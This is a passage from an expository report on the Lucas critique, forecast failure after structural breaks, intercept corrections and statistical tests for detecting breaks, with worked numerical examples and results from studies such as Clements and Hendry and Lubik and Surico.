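The backward-looking model was more stable, but the researchers still found a break in 1983 when they searched for the most likely date. For the forward-looking model with persistent shocks, correcting for the small sample raised the p-value for the 1979 break from 0.0015 to 0.11, which weakens the evidence against that model.

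The simple forward-looking model's predictions of inflation tended to move in the opposite direction to actual inflation, both before and after 1979. Its instability came entirely from shifts in its intercepts. Because the model was a weak competitor from the start, its failure is only weak evidence that people do not look ahead, though it is good evidence against the model itself.

Estrella and Fuhrer point out that a backward-looking model could be stable either because policy has changed too little to disrupt it or because people really do form their expectations from past values. These explanations are hard to distinguish using historical data alone, so Rudebusch simulated economies in which people look ahead, making the Lucas critique true by construction, and measured how visible its effects would be.

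Each simulation ran for 240 quarters, with a change in the central bank's rule halfway through. Rudebusch took the rules from published estimates of American policy. In one pair of rules, the Federal Reserve raised interest rates by 0.81 percentage points for each point of inflation from 1960 to 1979, and by 1.53 points from 1987 to 1997. He fitted a backward-looking model to the simulated data and applied the Chow test, which checks whether separate coefficients for each half fit significantly better than a single set for the whole run. He did this 5,000 times for each combination of economy and rules.

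A test at the 5 per cent level finds a break about 5 per cent of the time when there is none. In the economies where people looked ahead, the median detection rate was 6 per cent and the highest was 15.8 per cent. The estimated coefficients also differed little on average from one policy rule to another, so the low detection rates did not come from missing large changes. When Rudebusch roughly doubled the effect of interest rates on output, the highest detection rate rose to 45 per cent.

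Two features of the simulations limit this result. In Rudebusch's model, a central bank that raises interest rates by less than the rise in inflation destabilizes the economy, so he increased the inflation response in two of the early rules to 1.1 and scaled up the later rules paired with them by a similar proportion. He also left the constants out of all his equations, so a change in the central bank's inflation target could not shift an intercept. He acknowledges in a note that this omits an obvious effect of the critique. In the unemployment example, it would remove the whole difference between the first two rows of the table. His result therefore applies to changes in how strongly a central bank reacts to inflation, but not to changes in the average inflation it aims for.

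Lubik and Surico kept the weak early response in their simulations, where the central bank's long-run increase in interest rates for each point of inflation goes from 0.4 to 1.5 points. Under the weaker response, many different paths for inflation are consistent with rational expectations, and the economy is much more volatile. The change in policy therefore alters the coefficients of a fitted backward-looking model and shrinks its random errors, by more than half for inflation and by about half for output.

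The ordinary Chow test assumes that errors are equally variable before and after a break. In 20,000 simulations, Lubik and Surico compared it with a test that allows the variability to change. The table shows how often each test found the break.

| Simulated policy change | Equation | Ordinary test | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak to strong response | Inflation | 9% | 45% |
| Weak to strong response | Output | 3% | 17% |
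| Strong to stronger response | Inflation | 10% | 23% |
| Strong to stronger response | Output | 6% | 16% |

Even the corrected test missed most of the breaks. With about twice as much data, it found 78 per cent of those in the inflation equation but still only 12 per cent of those in the output equation.

Lubik and Surico then applied both tests to American data from 1960 to 2005. With the ordinary test, they found no break in the equations for inflation and output. With the corrected test, they found breaks in both. They dated the break in the interest rate equation to 1980, in inflation to 1981 and in output to 1983. A new policy that gradually changed private behaviour would be expected to produce that order, but the dates do not establish the cause. Some economists attribute the lower volatility after the early 1980s to smaller shocks. In Lubik and Surico's model, smaller shocks could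 explain it, but only the change in policy could also explain why inflation became less persistent.

The disagreement with Rudebusch is partly about statistics and partly about history. Lubik and Surico's correction makes breaks easier to detect, but they also simulate a larger change in how the economy works. The correction made less difference when they simulated a milder change, in which the response rose from 1.5 to 2.5. If their account of the 1970s is right, there is reason to think the critique mattered then, but milder policy changes may have had little detectable effect.

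### Models built from preferences and technology

Lucas's proposed remedy was to estimate how $\theta$ depends on $\lambda$. Economists have mostly tried to do this with models based on "deep" parameters, which describe what people want and what they can produce, such as how patient households are and how much output a machine yields. The analyst works out the best decisions for households and firms under each policy and derives $\theta$ from them. In the unemployment example, an analyst who understood the sellers' problem could have calculated every row of the table in advance.

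A more limited method is to keep an existing model and replace only its treatment of expectations. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* does this with two models from the time of Lucas's critique, simulating different rates of money growth with expectations that adjust to each policy.

Deep parameters are stable only if the model describes people correctly. Estrella and Fuhrer note that a mistake about people's aims, constraints or how they form expectations can make the estimated parameters change when policy changes. Rudebusch lists several models of this kind that failed stability tests. With Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, he rejected stability for equations that derive business investment from firms' efforts to maximize their value. Daniel Swaine rejected it for a model of the whole economy based on tastes and technology.

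A parameter can drift because the model leaves something out, so these failures do not show that tastes themselves changed. Either way, an analyst cannot confidently apply the estimate to a new policy. Some deep parameters are also likely to change for reasons unrelated to policy. Lucas, for example, thought that technological change shifted production functions, which relate inputs to output, in a way that random drift probably described well.

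Economists also disagree about what makes a parameter deep. Noahpinion's *The Lucas Critique and Hard Money* (2012) criticises macroeconomists for deciding by consensus, without evidence, whether a model satisfies the critique, and for exempting assumptions about technology shocks from scrutiny. Lubik and Surico, who favour structural models, point out that these models often describe the central bank by a simple rule that is not derived from the bank's own objectives, so they may be open to the critique as well.

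Economists can still use structural models to reason about a policy that nobody has tried, for which a backward-looking model has no relevant data. Estrella and Fuhrer do not consider the attempt to build structural models misguided, and recommend that economists test every model for stability before using it to analyse policy. Lucas and Thomas Sargent held a similar view, writing in 1981 that whether a particular model is structural is an empirical question.

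### When the effect is large

A policy that people expect to end can have a very large effect. Lucas illustrated this with the investment tax credit, which lets firms deduct part of the cost of new equipment from their tax bills. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the credit's effect by assuming that firms regard every change in it as permanent. But a government that uses the credit to fight recessions wants firms to regard it as temporary, so that they invest sooner.

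Lucas calculated how much more a firm's desired stock of equipment would rise under a credit that comes and goes than under one that firms believe to be permanent:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{1 + r + (q - p)(1 - \delta)}{r + \delta}$$

Here $r$ is the annual cost of capital, which Lucas set at 0.14, and $\delta$ is the annual rate at which equipment wears out, which he set at 0.15. $q$ is the probability that an absent credit will be available next year, and $p$ is the probability that an existing one will continue. If firms expect no credit but would expect to keep one if it were introduced, $q$ is 0 and $p$ is 1, and the ratio is 1, as it should be. If the credit lasts for one year and then disappears for an average of five, $q$ is 0.2 and $p$ is 0, and the ratio is 1.31 divided by 0.29, or about 4.5. A credit that never lasts more than a year but almost always returns the year after it lapses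 gives a ratio of about 7.

These figures assume that firms can adjust fully within a year, and Lucas expected a smaller ratio with more realistic delays. He still thought the credit's potential effect might be several times larger than the standard estimate.

For a small change in policy, the change in a coefficient is approximately

$$\Delta\theta \approx \frac{\partial\theta}{\partial\lambda}\,\Delta\lambda$$

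so it can be negligible either because the rule has hardly moved or because the coefficient is insensitive to it. The tax credit has a large effect because firms gain a lot by buying a machine a year earlier. In Rudebusch's simulations, output reacted only weakly to interest rates, so even a clear change in the central bank's rule altered people's decisions very little.

The critique is therefore correct, but its effect is usually small for forecasts a few quarters ahead, and for policy changes that resemble earlier ones and give people little reason to alter their plans. The effect is much larger when a policy changes the average level that people expect, as in the unemployment example, or rewards them for acting before a deadline. It can also matter when a policy is unlike any in the record. Rudebusch warns that a model that held up through past policy changes may still be unsuitable for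 analysing changes unlike them.

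## Which changes cause lasting errors, and how forecasts can adapt

Many events can alter a fitted relation, including policy changes, wars, inventions and financial crises. Some of these changes make forecasts inaccurate for years and others have almost no effect on them, depending mostly on whether they move the average level of the series. When the average moves, a forecaster can often correct the forecasts quickly without knowing the cause. But the correction makes the forecasts noisier, and it does not show how the outcome would respond to a new policy.

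### Nine sources of error

*Policy Analysis, Forediction, and Forecast Failure* (Castle, Hendry and Martinez, 2016) uses a classification of forecast errors that builds on 1990s work by Michael Clements and David Hendry. The classification separates estimating a number imprecisely (mis-estimation), using the wrong equation (mis-specification) and missing a change. Each mistake can affect the average level of the outcome, the slope of its response to a policy or input, or terms the forecaster does not observe.

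| | Mis-estimation | Mis-specification | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average level | Sampling error in the estimated average | The model has the wrong average, for instance because it ignores an old shift | The average shifts |
| Slope | Sampling error in the coefficient | The coefficient is wrong however long the record | The response changes |
| Unobserved terms | The latest data are inaccurate | The model omits a variable | A random shock arrives |

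Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, sort sources of forecast error by whether they average out to zero. Random shocks do, so they make individual forecasts inaccurate without pushing them all in the same direction. Sampling errors are usually small if the record is long. Sources that do not average out to zero cause errors of the same sign period after period, and the most damaging of these is a location shift.

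Omitting an important variable from a model does little harm to its forecasts as long as that variable keeps its usual level. Suppose the omitted variable adds 2 to the outcome on average. The fitted intercept will be 2 higher to compensate, so the forecasts will be less precise than they could be but right on average. If the variable's contribution later rises from 2 to 3, the forecasts become 1 too low on average, and the forecaster sees a location shift with no visible cause.

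A failed forecast is poor evidence against the theory behind it. When an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13, NASA's forecast of the time of the moon landing failed completely. Newton's laws still held, and NASA used them and the same methods of calculation to bring the crew home. Castle and colleagues contrast this with a Newtonian forecast that clocks on fast-moving satellites will still agree with clocks on the ground after ten years. That forecast fails because the theory is wrong about the clocks, which drift apart because of relativity.

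In either case, the plan that relied on the forecast fails. Central banks publish an account of the economy alongside their forecasts and use both to justify a decision. If the two agree closely and the forecasts turn out badly wrong, the account and the decision lose their justification too, even if the model is sound. The consequences can be large. Castle and colleagues cite an estimate by Sinclair, Tien and Gamber that the Federal Reserve's overpredictions of output and inflation in 2007 and 2008 led it to tighten monetary policy enough to reduce growth by almost 1.5 percentage points.

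### Why errors persist after a location shift

Many economic models contain a long-run average and forecast that the series will return to it. A simple invented case is

$$y_t = y_{t-1} - 0.5\,(y_{t-1} - 6) + e_t$$

in which half of any gap between the series and its average of 6 closes each period, and $e_t$ is a random shock. If the average shifts to 9, the series climbs from 6 to 7.5, then 8.25, then about 8.63, leaving shocks aside. A forecaster who still uses the old equation, but starts each forecast from the latest value, predicts 6, 6.75 and about 7.13. Every forecast is 1.5 too low. Even after the series has settled at 9, the equation implies a fall to 7.5 in the next period.

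The error persists even with up-to-date data because the equation still contains the outdated average. Clements and Hendry derive the same result for systems of several variables, where the average error one period after the shift equals the error in the first period and stays at that level until the forecaster changes the model. This affects any model with a well-defined long-run level, including one that described the economy perfectly before the shift.

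For a trend forecast, the average whose change causes lasting errors is the growth rate. In the invented example from the start of the report, an index that had doubled every 7 months slows to doubling every 14. If the forecaster restarts from the latest value each month but keeps the old growth rate, every forecast for the next month is about 5 per cent too high. If the forecaster keeps extending the original trend line instead, the error grows every month.

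A change in slope has a different effect. Considering only the "change" column of the table, the forecast error is

$$\text{error} = (\mu^* - \mu) + (b^* - b)(z - \bar{z} + \delta) + \text{random terms}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average outcome, $b$ is the effect of the policy variable $z$, $\bar{z}$ is that variable's usual level, and $\delta$ is a deliberate policy change. Asterisks mark values after the break. If policy only fluctuates around its usual level, $\delta$ is zero and $z - \bar{z}$ averages zero, so the second term averages zero however much $b$ has changed. If policy moves to a new level and stays there, the second term becomes an error of constant sign. This error disappears only if $b$ stays the same after the break, as it would if the policy variable were super exogenous.

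### A boom and a policy change at the same time

Castle and colleagues simulate an economy in which both terms matter. The target $y$ could be inflation, $x$ the excess demand that drives it, and $z$ the interest rate, measured from its usual level. Two outside influences, $w_1$ and $w_2$, each average 2. Leaving out the random shocks and the time subscripts, the economy starts as

$$y = 1 + x + w_1, \qquad x = 1 - z + w_2$$

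With $z$ at zero, demand averages 3 and the target averages 6. Raising the interest rate by 1 lowers demand by 1, which lowers the target by 1.

The central bank considers the forecast too high and raises the rate by 1. At that moment an unexpected boom changes every coefficient:

$$y = 2 + 0.5x + 2w_1, \qquad x = 2 - 1.5z + 2w_2$$

If the bank had not changed the rate, demand would now average 6 and the target 9. The interest rate has a stronger effect on demand than before, but demand has only half its old effect on the target. A one-unit rise in the rate therefore lowers the target by 0.75.

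The bank forecasts 5, which is the old average of 6 minus the expected effect of 1. The rate takes one period to affect demand, so the target first jumps to 9, then falls by 0.75 and settles at 8.25. The location shift accounts for 3 of the 3.25 error, and the weaker response accounts for the other 0.25.

In this example, the intercepts and the other coefficients both contribute to the location shift. Raising only the two intercepts from 1 to 2 would have moved the target's average from 6 to 8. Changing only the other coefficients would have moved it to 7.5, because some of them multiply influences that average 2. The location shift in the formula includes any movement in the average, whichever coefficient causes it, so the second term contains only what depends on moving the policy variable.

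Suppose instead that the average had stayed at 6 and only the response had weakened. While the rate was unchanged, the bank's forecasts would have been right on average, giving little reason to suspect the model. After the one-unit rise, the bank would have forecast 5, but the target would have averaged 5.25. The policy change would have caused this lasting error by exposing a fault that had not mattered before.

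### Repairing the level

The most common repair is an intercept correction, which adds recent forecast errors to the next forecast. If the last forecast was 1.5 too low, the forecaster raises the next one by 1.5. Another is differencing, which means using the model's equation for the change in the series from one period to the next. The long-run average is the same in both periods, so it cancels. For the invented series that returns halfway to its average each period, the differenced forecast is

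$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = y_t + 0.5\,(y_t - y_{t-1})$$

After the shift from 6 to 9, the first two values are 6 and 7.5. The formula then forecasts 8.25 for the next value, which is correct apart from the random shock. Adding the latest error to the old model's forecast gives the same answer one period ahead.

Both methods double the variance of the next forecast's error. The latest error combines the lasting effect of the shift with a temporary random shock, and the forecaster has to add both to the next forecast. That forecast's error then includes the old shock as well as a new one. The table assumes that the shock has a variance of 0.25 and shows the average error in several periods after the shift, followed by the variance around that average.

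| Method | 1st period | 2nd | 3rd | 5th | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Old model plus latest error, or differenced model | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Repeat the latest value | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Old model plus average of last four errors | 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Old model plus weighted average of past errors | 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
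| Average of the first two methods | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.31 |

The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the average error. From the second period after the shift, differencing reduces it from the old model's 2.5 to 0.5. Without a shift, differencing doubles it from 0.25 to 0.5. Differencing is therefore worth using after a shift only if the old model's repeated error is larger than the standard deviation of the shock, which is 0.5 here.

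No method in the table does better than the old model in the first period, because the data do not yet reflect the shift. Differencing does slightly worse, since it has the same average error and a higher variance. Clements and Hendry make the same point about their simplest device, which forecasts that the latest rate of change will continue. It has no advantage in bias when the break comes after the forecast, and gains one only as the break moves further into the past.

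### Shorter windows and weights

Forecasters can also re-estimate the model on recent data. If they re-estimate only the average, using only the last four periods, this is the same as adding the average of the last four errors to the forecast. As the fourth row of the table shows, this method takes four periods to recover fully, but its variance is only a quarter higher than the old model's.

Adding new data to a long record is much slower. With 100 periods from before the shift and four from after it, the re-estimated average has barely moved and the repeated error is still 1.44. Discarding the old data would fix this but leave only a few observations for estimating the slope, which may not have changed. Giving recent errors more weight is less drastic. In the fifth row of the table, the latest error gets 40 per cent of the weight, and each earlier error gets three fifths as much as the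 one after it. This method has the same variance as the four-period average and reacts faster at first, but part of the old error remains for longer.

The best window depends on when the break happened and how large it was, which forecasters usually don't know. A window that begins before the break mixes data with two different averages, and one that begins long after it leaves out usable data.

### British wages after 1979

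Clements and Hendry (1996), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, tested some of these repairs on British wages, prices and unemployment. They fitted a model to data up to the end of 1979, the year Margaret Thatcher took office, and used it to forecast up to early 1993. The model included a long-run relation between the three series, and its forecasts returned to that relation after any departure. The recession of 1979 to 1981 and the new government's policies may have changed that relation.

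The model's forecasts of quarterly wage growth were about 0.8 percentage points too high on average, when actual growth averaged about 2 per cent. When Clements and Hendry deleted the long-run relation from the equations, the average error fell to 0.4 points, even though the deleted terms had been statistically significant in the earlier data and had improved the fit.

The table gives their results for the level of wages one year and three years ahead, in approximate percentages. The last column for each horizon combines the average error with the spread around it. The model in differences leaves out the long-run relation and forecasts changes from past changes.

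| Method | 1 year: overestimate | Spread | Combined | 3 years: overestimate | Spread | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.6 | 3.8 | 5.2 | 8.9 | 3.7 | 9.6 |
| Plus latest error | 0.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 12.2 | 12.6 |
| Plus average of last four errors | 1.3 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Model in differences | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 7.0 | 2.8 | 7.5 |

Adding the latest error removed most of the overestimate at both horizons. This improved the one-year forecasts overall but made the three-year forecasts worse than the original model's. The forecaster adds the correction in every quarter of the forecast, so any random shock it contains accumulates. Averaging four errors reduced this problem. Clements and Hendry also tried applying the correction to the first quarter only, which hardly affected the spread but left almost all of the overestimate at three years.

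A trend forecaster faces the same difficulty. Suppose the monthly growth of an index varies randomly by 2 percentage points around its average. Extending the latest month's growth over 28 months multiplies that random part by 28, giving an uncertainty of about 56 points in logarithms. The forecast could then be too high or too low by a factor of 1.75. Using the average growth of the last 12 months reduces the uncertainty to about 16 points, but the forecast then takes a year to reflect a slowdown fully.

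### Combining forecasts and planning for the worst case

Averaging forecasts from different models can help if a shift pushes their errors in different directions. If one forecast is too low by 3 and another is too high by 1, their average is too low by only 1. Models that share the same outdated average are all wrong in the same direction, so averaging their forecasts does not remove that error. Clements and Hendry remark that people usually justify combining forecasts without emphasizing instability, so it is not always clear why combining works when there are breaks. In the earlier table of methods, mixing the old model with its corrected version loses little accuracy in stable periods but removes only half of the lasting error.

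A forecaster who cannot judge how likely a shift is may choose the forecast with the smallest loss in the worst case. Consider the second period after a possible shift in the invented series. The forecaster has to decide in advance what share $k$ of the latest error to add. With a shock variance of 0.25 and a possible shift that causes a repeated error of 1.5, the expected squared errors are

$$\text{no shift: } 0.25(1 + k^2), \qquad \text{shift: } 0.25(1 + k^2) + 2.25(1 - k)^2$$

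The expected squared error is never smaller with a shift than without one, so a shift is the worst case, and adding a share of 0.9 minimizes the error in that case. The expected squared error is then 0.475 with a shift and about 0.45 without one, compared with 2.5 and 0.25 if nothing is added.

This protection makes forecasts considerably less accurate on average if shifts are rare. A forecaster who puts the probability of a shift at 5 per cent would do best on average by adding only 31 per cent of the latest error, for an expected squared error of 0.33 instead of 0.45. The best share also depends on the largest shift the forecaster is willing to consider, and it approaches the whole of the latest error if shifts can be any size.

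Of these methods, only worst-case reasoning can provide some protection before a break, and it needs information from outside the data. If the forecaster knows that a shift could add 1.5 to the next value and could not reduce it, raising the forecast by 0.75 halves the largest possible average error. But if no shift occurs, the raised forecast will be 0.75 too high on average. If a shift of the same size could occur in either direction, the original forecast already minimizes the largest possible average error.

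### A controlled experiment

It is hard to tell how much of a forecast error in real data comes from a break, because nobody observes the same series without it. *SynForecast* (Sprangers, Challu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with software that can generate an artificial series twice from the same random numbers, once with a level shift and once without, so the two versions are identical up to the break.

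For this experiment, they generated sets of 300 monthly series, each 144 months long, and repeated the exercise five times. The shift was three times the typical standard deviation of the series. Three methods forecast the last 18 months:

- Seasonal Naive repeats the value from the same month of the last observed year.
- AutoETS fits exponential smoothing, which gives recent observations more weight, to the whole history and chooses the form of the model automatically.
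- NHITS is a neural network that takes only the latest 18 months as its input.

The researchers divided each model's average absolute error by the error from repeating the previous year's value within the historical data. Without a break, the resulting scores were 1.01 for Seasonal Naive, 0.81 for AutoETS and 0.72 for NHITS. The table shows how much the shift added to these errors.

| Position of the shift | Seasonal Naive | AutoETS | NHITS |
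|---|---|---|---|
| 72 months before the forecast | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 36 months before | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 18 months before | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 6 months before | 1.14 | 0.15 | 1.39 |
| 1 month before | 1.62 | 1.44 | 1.90 |
| 6 months after the forecast begins | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.33 |

AutoETS had adjusted almost completely within six months, with the trade-off that older breaks added a small permanent error. The effect of a shift's timing is easiest to see in Seasonal Naive, which repeats the last 12 months to fill its 18 monthly forecasts. A shift one month back leaves 17 of those forecasts at the old level, and a shift six months back leaves 12. The added errors, 1.62 and 1.14, are in almost exactly the same ratio. Once the shift is a full year back, no forecasts remain at the old level.

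For a similar reason, old breaks do not affect NHITS forecasts, but a shift six months back reduced their accuracy more than that of either other method. Using only recent data is not enough for a method to adapt quickly if it cannot separate the outdated part of that data from the rest. The 18-month figure is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.23.

When the shift came after the forecasts had begun, all three methods failed, and the better ones lost nearly all their advantage. Adding the last row of the table to each method's error without a break gives totals between 2.0 and 2.2. The ranking for earlier breaks may not hold for other series, since the experiment used one type of artificial series and one size of shift. The researchers work for Nixtla, which develops the software, and say their evaluation is not independent.

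### Why a corrected forecast is not a guide to policy

Repeating the latest value or the latest change works after a break because the economy produced that value. Clements and Hendry explain that it already reflects the new average, the new response and the influence of every variable the forecaster left out. The forecaster does not have to identify any of these, but also learns nothing about them separately. A no-change forecast is the same whether the central bank plans to raise, cut or hold interest rates, so it cannot serve as a conditional forecast. Clements and Hendry write that such a device "closely tracks outcomes after the event" and does not really forecast.

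An intercept correction leaves the model's old estimate of the policy effect in place. In the simulated boom, the central bank can add its error of 3.25 to the next forecast and correctly predict 8.25 as long as it leaves the interest rate unchanged. If it then wants to bring the target back to 6, it will raise the rate by 2.25, because its model still implies that each unit increase lowers the target by 1. The true effect is 0.75 per unit, so the bank would need to raise the rate by 3, and the smaller increase lowers the target only to about 6.56.

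The forecasts made before that decision were accurate, so they gave no sign of the problem. They would have been just as accurate if the interest rate had lost all its effect on the target, because a constant correction can offset any error in the response as long as policy does not change. Castle and colleagues found that a correction based on a single observation after the break was enough for the next ten forecasts to pass a statistical test for constancy, even though the underlying model was still wrong.

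They propose a partial remedy for the policy effect. If an earlier one-unit rise in the rate lowered the target by 0.75 when the model implied a fall of 1, the bank can add 0.25 to its forecast for the next one-unit rise without waiting for a new error. This requires a past policy change to learn from and a response that departs from the model in the same way each time. In their simulation, the remedy would have corrected the forecast for the policy change but not for the boom that occurred at the same time.

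## How breaks are detected

A forecaster must detect a structural break before correcting for it, but ordinary scatter in the data can hide a real break or look like one. The right test depends on whether the forecaster knows the date of the suspected break, how many breaks there may be, and whether data are still arriving. Some tests check for changes in a model's coefficients, and others check for changes in the size of its forecast errors.

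### When the date is known

The Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, suits a break at a date that the analyst knows in advance, such as the day a law took effect. The analyst fits the model once to the whole record, then separately to the data before and after the date. The two separate fits together almost always have smaller squared errors, because they have twice as many coefficients to adjust. The test measures whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce:

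$$F = \frac{(S - S_1 - S_2)/k}{(S_1 + S_2)/(n - 2k)}$$

Here $S$ is the sum of squared errors from the single fit, $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the sums from the two separate fits, $k$ is the number of coefficients in the model, and $n$ is the number of observations.

Suppose an analyst fits a straight line to 40 monthly readings of an index, so $k$ is 2. The single line leaves a sum of squared errors of 14, and the two separate lines leave a combined 10. $F$ is then (4/2) divided by (10/36), or 7.2. Without a break, an $F$ this large would occur only about 0.2 per cent of the time, so the analyst would conclude that the line had changed.

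This calculation assumes that the errors are independent and equally variable before and after the date. If their variability changes, the test can miss breaks, as it did in Lubik and Surico's simulations. Hansen recommends a Wald test instead, which compares the two sets of coefficients directly and estimates the uncertainty of each set from its own period.

### When the date is unknown

When the date of a break is unknown, testing every possible date and reporting the most significant result raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64 per cent. Tests at neighbouring dates are not independent because they use nearly the same data, so the increase is smaller, but the false-alarm rate is still well above 5 per cent.

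Richard Quandt proposed in 1960 that analysts compute a test statistic for every possible break date and use the largest. Analysts had no general way to judge how large that statistic would be by chance until Donald Andrews worked out its distribution in 1993. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, lists tests for breaks of unknown timing among three major innovations of the preceding 15 years.

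In the Quandt–Andrews test, the analyst calculates a statistic for a break at each date in roughly the middle 70 per cent of the record and compares the largest one with a threshold meant for such a maximum. For a single coefficient, the 1 per cent threshold is 12.16, compared with 6.63 if the analyst had known the date in advance.

Hansen applied the test to a model for forecasting US gross domestic product (GDP), using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011 and letting seven coefficients change. The largest statistic was 27. The table shows how the chance of getting a statistic this large when there is no break depends on how that chance is calculated.

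| Method | p-value |
|---|---|
| Date treated as known in advance | 0.0003 |
| Search over dates, standard threshold | 0.008 |
| Search over dates, simulated threshold | 0.106 |

For the last row, Hansen kept the explanatory variables unchanged, generated artificial outcomes from a process with no break, and recorded the largest statistic. Repeating this at least 1,000 times shows how often a value of 27 or more arises by chance. He recommends the method because the standard threshold produces far too many false alarms in small samples.

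The simulated threshold also remains valid when the explanatory variables themselves have changed. Andrews's threshold assumes they have not, so a sudden change in an input can produce a large statistic even if the response is the same as before. A forecaster who wants to know whether the response stayed the same after the input path changed therefore needs the simulated threshold.

Once a test has found a break, its date is usually estimated as the one that gives the smallest sum of squared errors. Hansen estimated break dates this way for the GDP model and for the variance of its errors, which fell from 14.8 to 4.9 in the early 1980s. He calculated 90 per cent ranges for the dates by two methods, one from Jushan Bai and one from Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller. Elliott and Müller argue that Bai's ranges are too narrow for small and moderate breaks.

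| Suspected break | Best estimate | Bai's range | Elliott and Müller's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP model's coefficients | Late 1980 | Spring 1979 to spring 1982 | Spring 1981 to spring 2011 |
| Variance of its errors | Autumn 1983 | Spring to late 1983 | Late 1980 to late 1993 |

Elliott and Müller's range for the break date in the coefficients covers three decades and leaves out the best estimate. Hansen found that the squared errors had no clear minimum at any date, which is consistent with a weak break or none. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) explains that only the data near a break help to date it, and that larger changes are easier to date. Extending the record at either end would therefore help little.

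Breaks in a trend are harder to detect in a series where disturbances accumulate, as McKitrick argued they do in radiative forcing. A series like this can wander from its trend line for years while its underlying growth rate stays constant, and a test that treats the wandering as ordinary scatter will find breaks that never happened. Casini and Perron describe a test by Perron and Tomoyoshi Yabu that estimates how long disturbances last and adjusts the regression accordingly. Its false-alarm rate is nearly the same whether disturbances fade or accumulate.

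### When there may be several breaks

A test for one break can easily miss two. Suppose a series averages 6 for 30 periods, 9 for the next 30, and 6 again for the last 30. Ignoring scatter, the squared distances from the overall average of 7 add up to 180. Two breaks reduce this sum to zero, but the best single break reduces it only to 135, because one of the two segments still mixes both levels.

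Bai and Perron developed the standard method for finding several breaks. It finds the dates that minimize the sum of squared errors, subject to a minimum length for each segment. Trying every combination of dates soon becomes impractical as the number of breaks grows. In a record of 100 observations, there are 156,849 ways to place three breaks, ignoring the minimum length, but only 5,050 possible segments. The method calculates the squared errors for each segment once. It then finds the best single break for the data up to each date and uses those results to find the best two breaks, then the best three.

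The analyst still has to decide how many breaks to allow, since each extra one improves the fit. Bai and Perron's sequential test starts with no breaks and checks whether adding one improves the fit by more than chance would. If so, it checks for another within each segment, and continues until no further break is significant. In the example above, the test can stop at zero breaks because adding one improves the fit so little.

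Casini and Perron recommend starting with a "double maximum" test, which compares no breaks with any number of breaks up to a limit, usually five. In simulations, it was almost as good at detecting breaks as a test that used the correct number. If the double maximum test finds any breaks, the analyst can begin the sequential test at one break or more.

Even large breaks can be hard to detect if the model leaves some breaks out. The test statistic divides the apparent change by an estimate of the ordinary scatter in the data, and the omitted breaks inflate that estimate. For some tests, the chance of detection falls towards zero as the breaks get bigger.

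Some analysts find breaks one at a time, splitting the record at the largest break and then searching each part for more. For shifts in an average, this method works if the record is long enough. Casini and Perron cite a 2017 result by Yang that the method fails for breaks in a linear trend, so a trend forecaster should estimate all the break dates together.

### When data are still arriving

A forecaster who applies an ordinary test every month will eventually get a false alarm, just as one who tests many dates will. Monitoring methods allow for this by setting a threshold for the whole monitoring period or by controlling how often false alarms occur.

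Many detection methods use the cumulative sum (CUSUM) of forecast errors, an approach that R. L. Brown, James Durbin and J. M. Evans applied to regression models in 1975. While the model remains valid, positive and negative errors tend to cancel. After a location shift, most errors have the same sign, so their sum grows steadily even if no single error is unusually large.

In one common version, the forecaster watches for outcomes that are too low by updating the sum each period:

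$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + d_t - 0.5)$$

Here $d_t$ is the amount by which the forecast exceeded the outcome, measured in standard deviations of the usual forecast error. Subtracting 0.5 each period keeps the sum near zero when nothing has changed, and the maximum prevents a run of outcomes above the forecast from offsetting later shortfalls. The forecaster raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold, for example 5.

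If the outcome drops permanently by one standard deviation, the sum rises by an average of 0.5 each period and reaches the threshold of 5 after about 10 periods. If there is no shift and the errors are independent and normally distributed, a false alarm occurs about once every 940 periods. Lowering the threshold to 4 reduces the delay to about 8 periods but makes false alarms almost three times as frequent.

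Another rule is to wait for a single outcome at least three standard deviations below its forecast. This has a similar false-alarm rate, about one in 740 periods, but takes an average of 44 periods to detect the same shift. It is better suited to sudden, large shifts.

### When forecasts get worse

The tests described so far look for changes in an equation. Forecast users may care more about whether the forecasts are as accurate as the model's record suggested they would be. Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, define a forecast breakdown as performance that is significantly worse after the fitting period than during it.

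The analyst first chooses a measure of loss, such as the squared error. The surprise loss at each date is the loss from that forecast minus the average loss in the fitting period:

$$SL_t = L_t - \bar{L}_{\text{fit}}$$

The test statistic is the average surprise loss over $n$ forecasts, divided by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\sqrt{n}\;\overline{SL}}{\hat\sigma}$$

Here $\hat\sigma$ measures the variability of the losses and accounts for both averages being estimates. If performance has not changed, $t$ approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, so a value above 1.64 indicates a breakdown at the 5 per cent level. The test also includes a correction for overfitting. A forecaster chooses coefficients to make errors small in the fitting period, so later errors are usually a little larger even when nothing has changed.

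The model need not be correctly specified, because the test compares its errors only with its own errors in the fitting period. Suppose a correct model would have an average squared error of 0.25, and a cruder model that omits a variable has 0.5. If the cruder model's average is still 0.5 after the fitting period, its surprise loss is zero and it passes. If the omitted variable later moves to a new level and makes the forecasts 1 too low on average, the average squared error rises to 1.5, so the surprise loss is 1.

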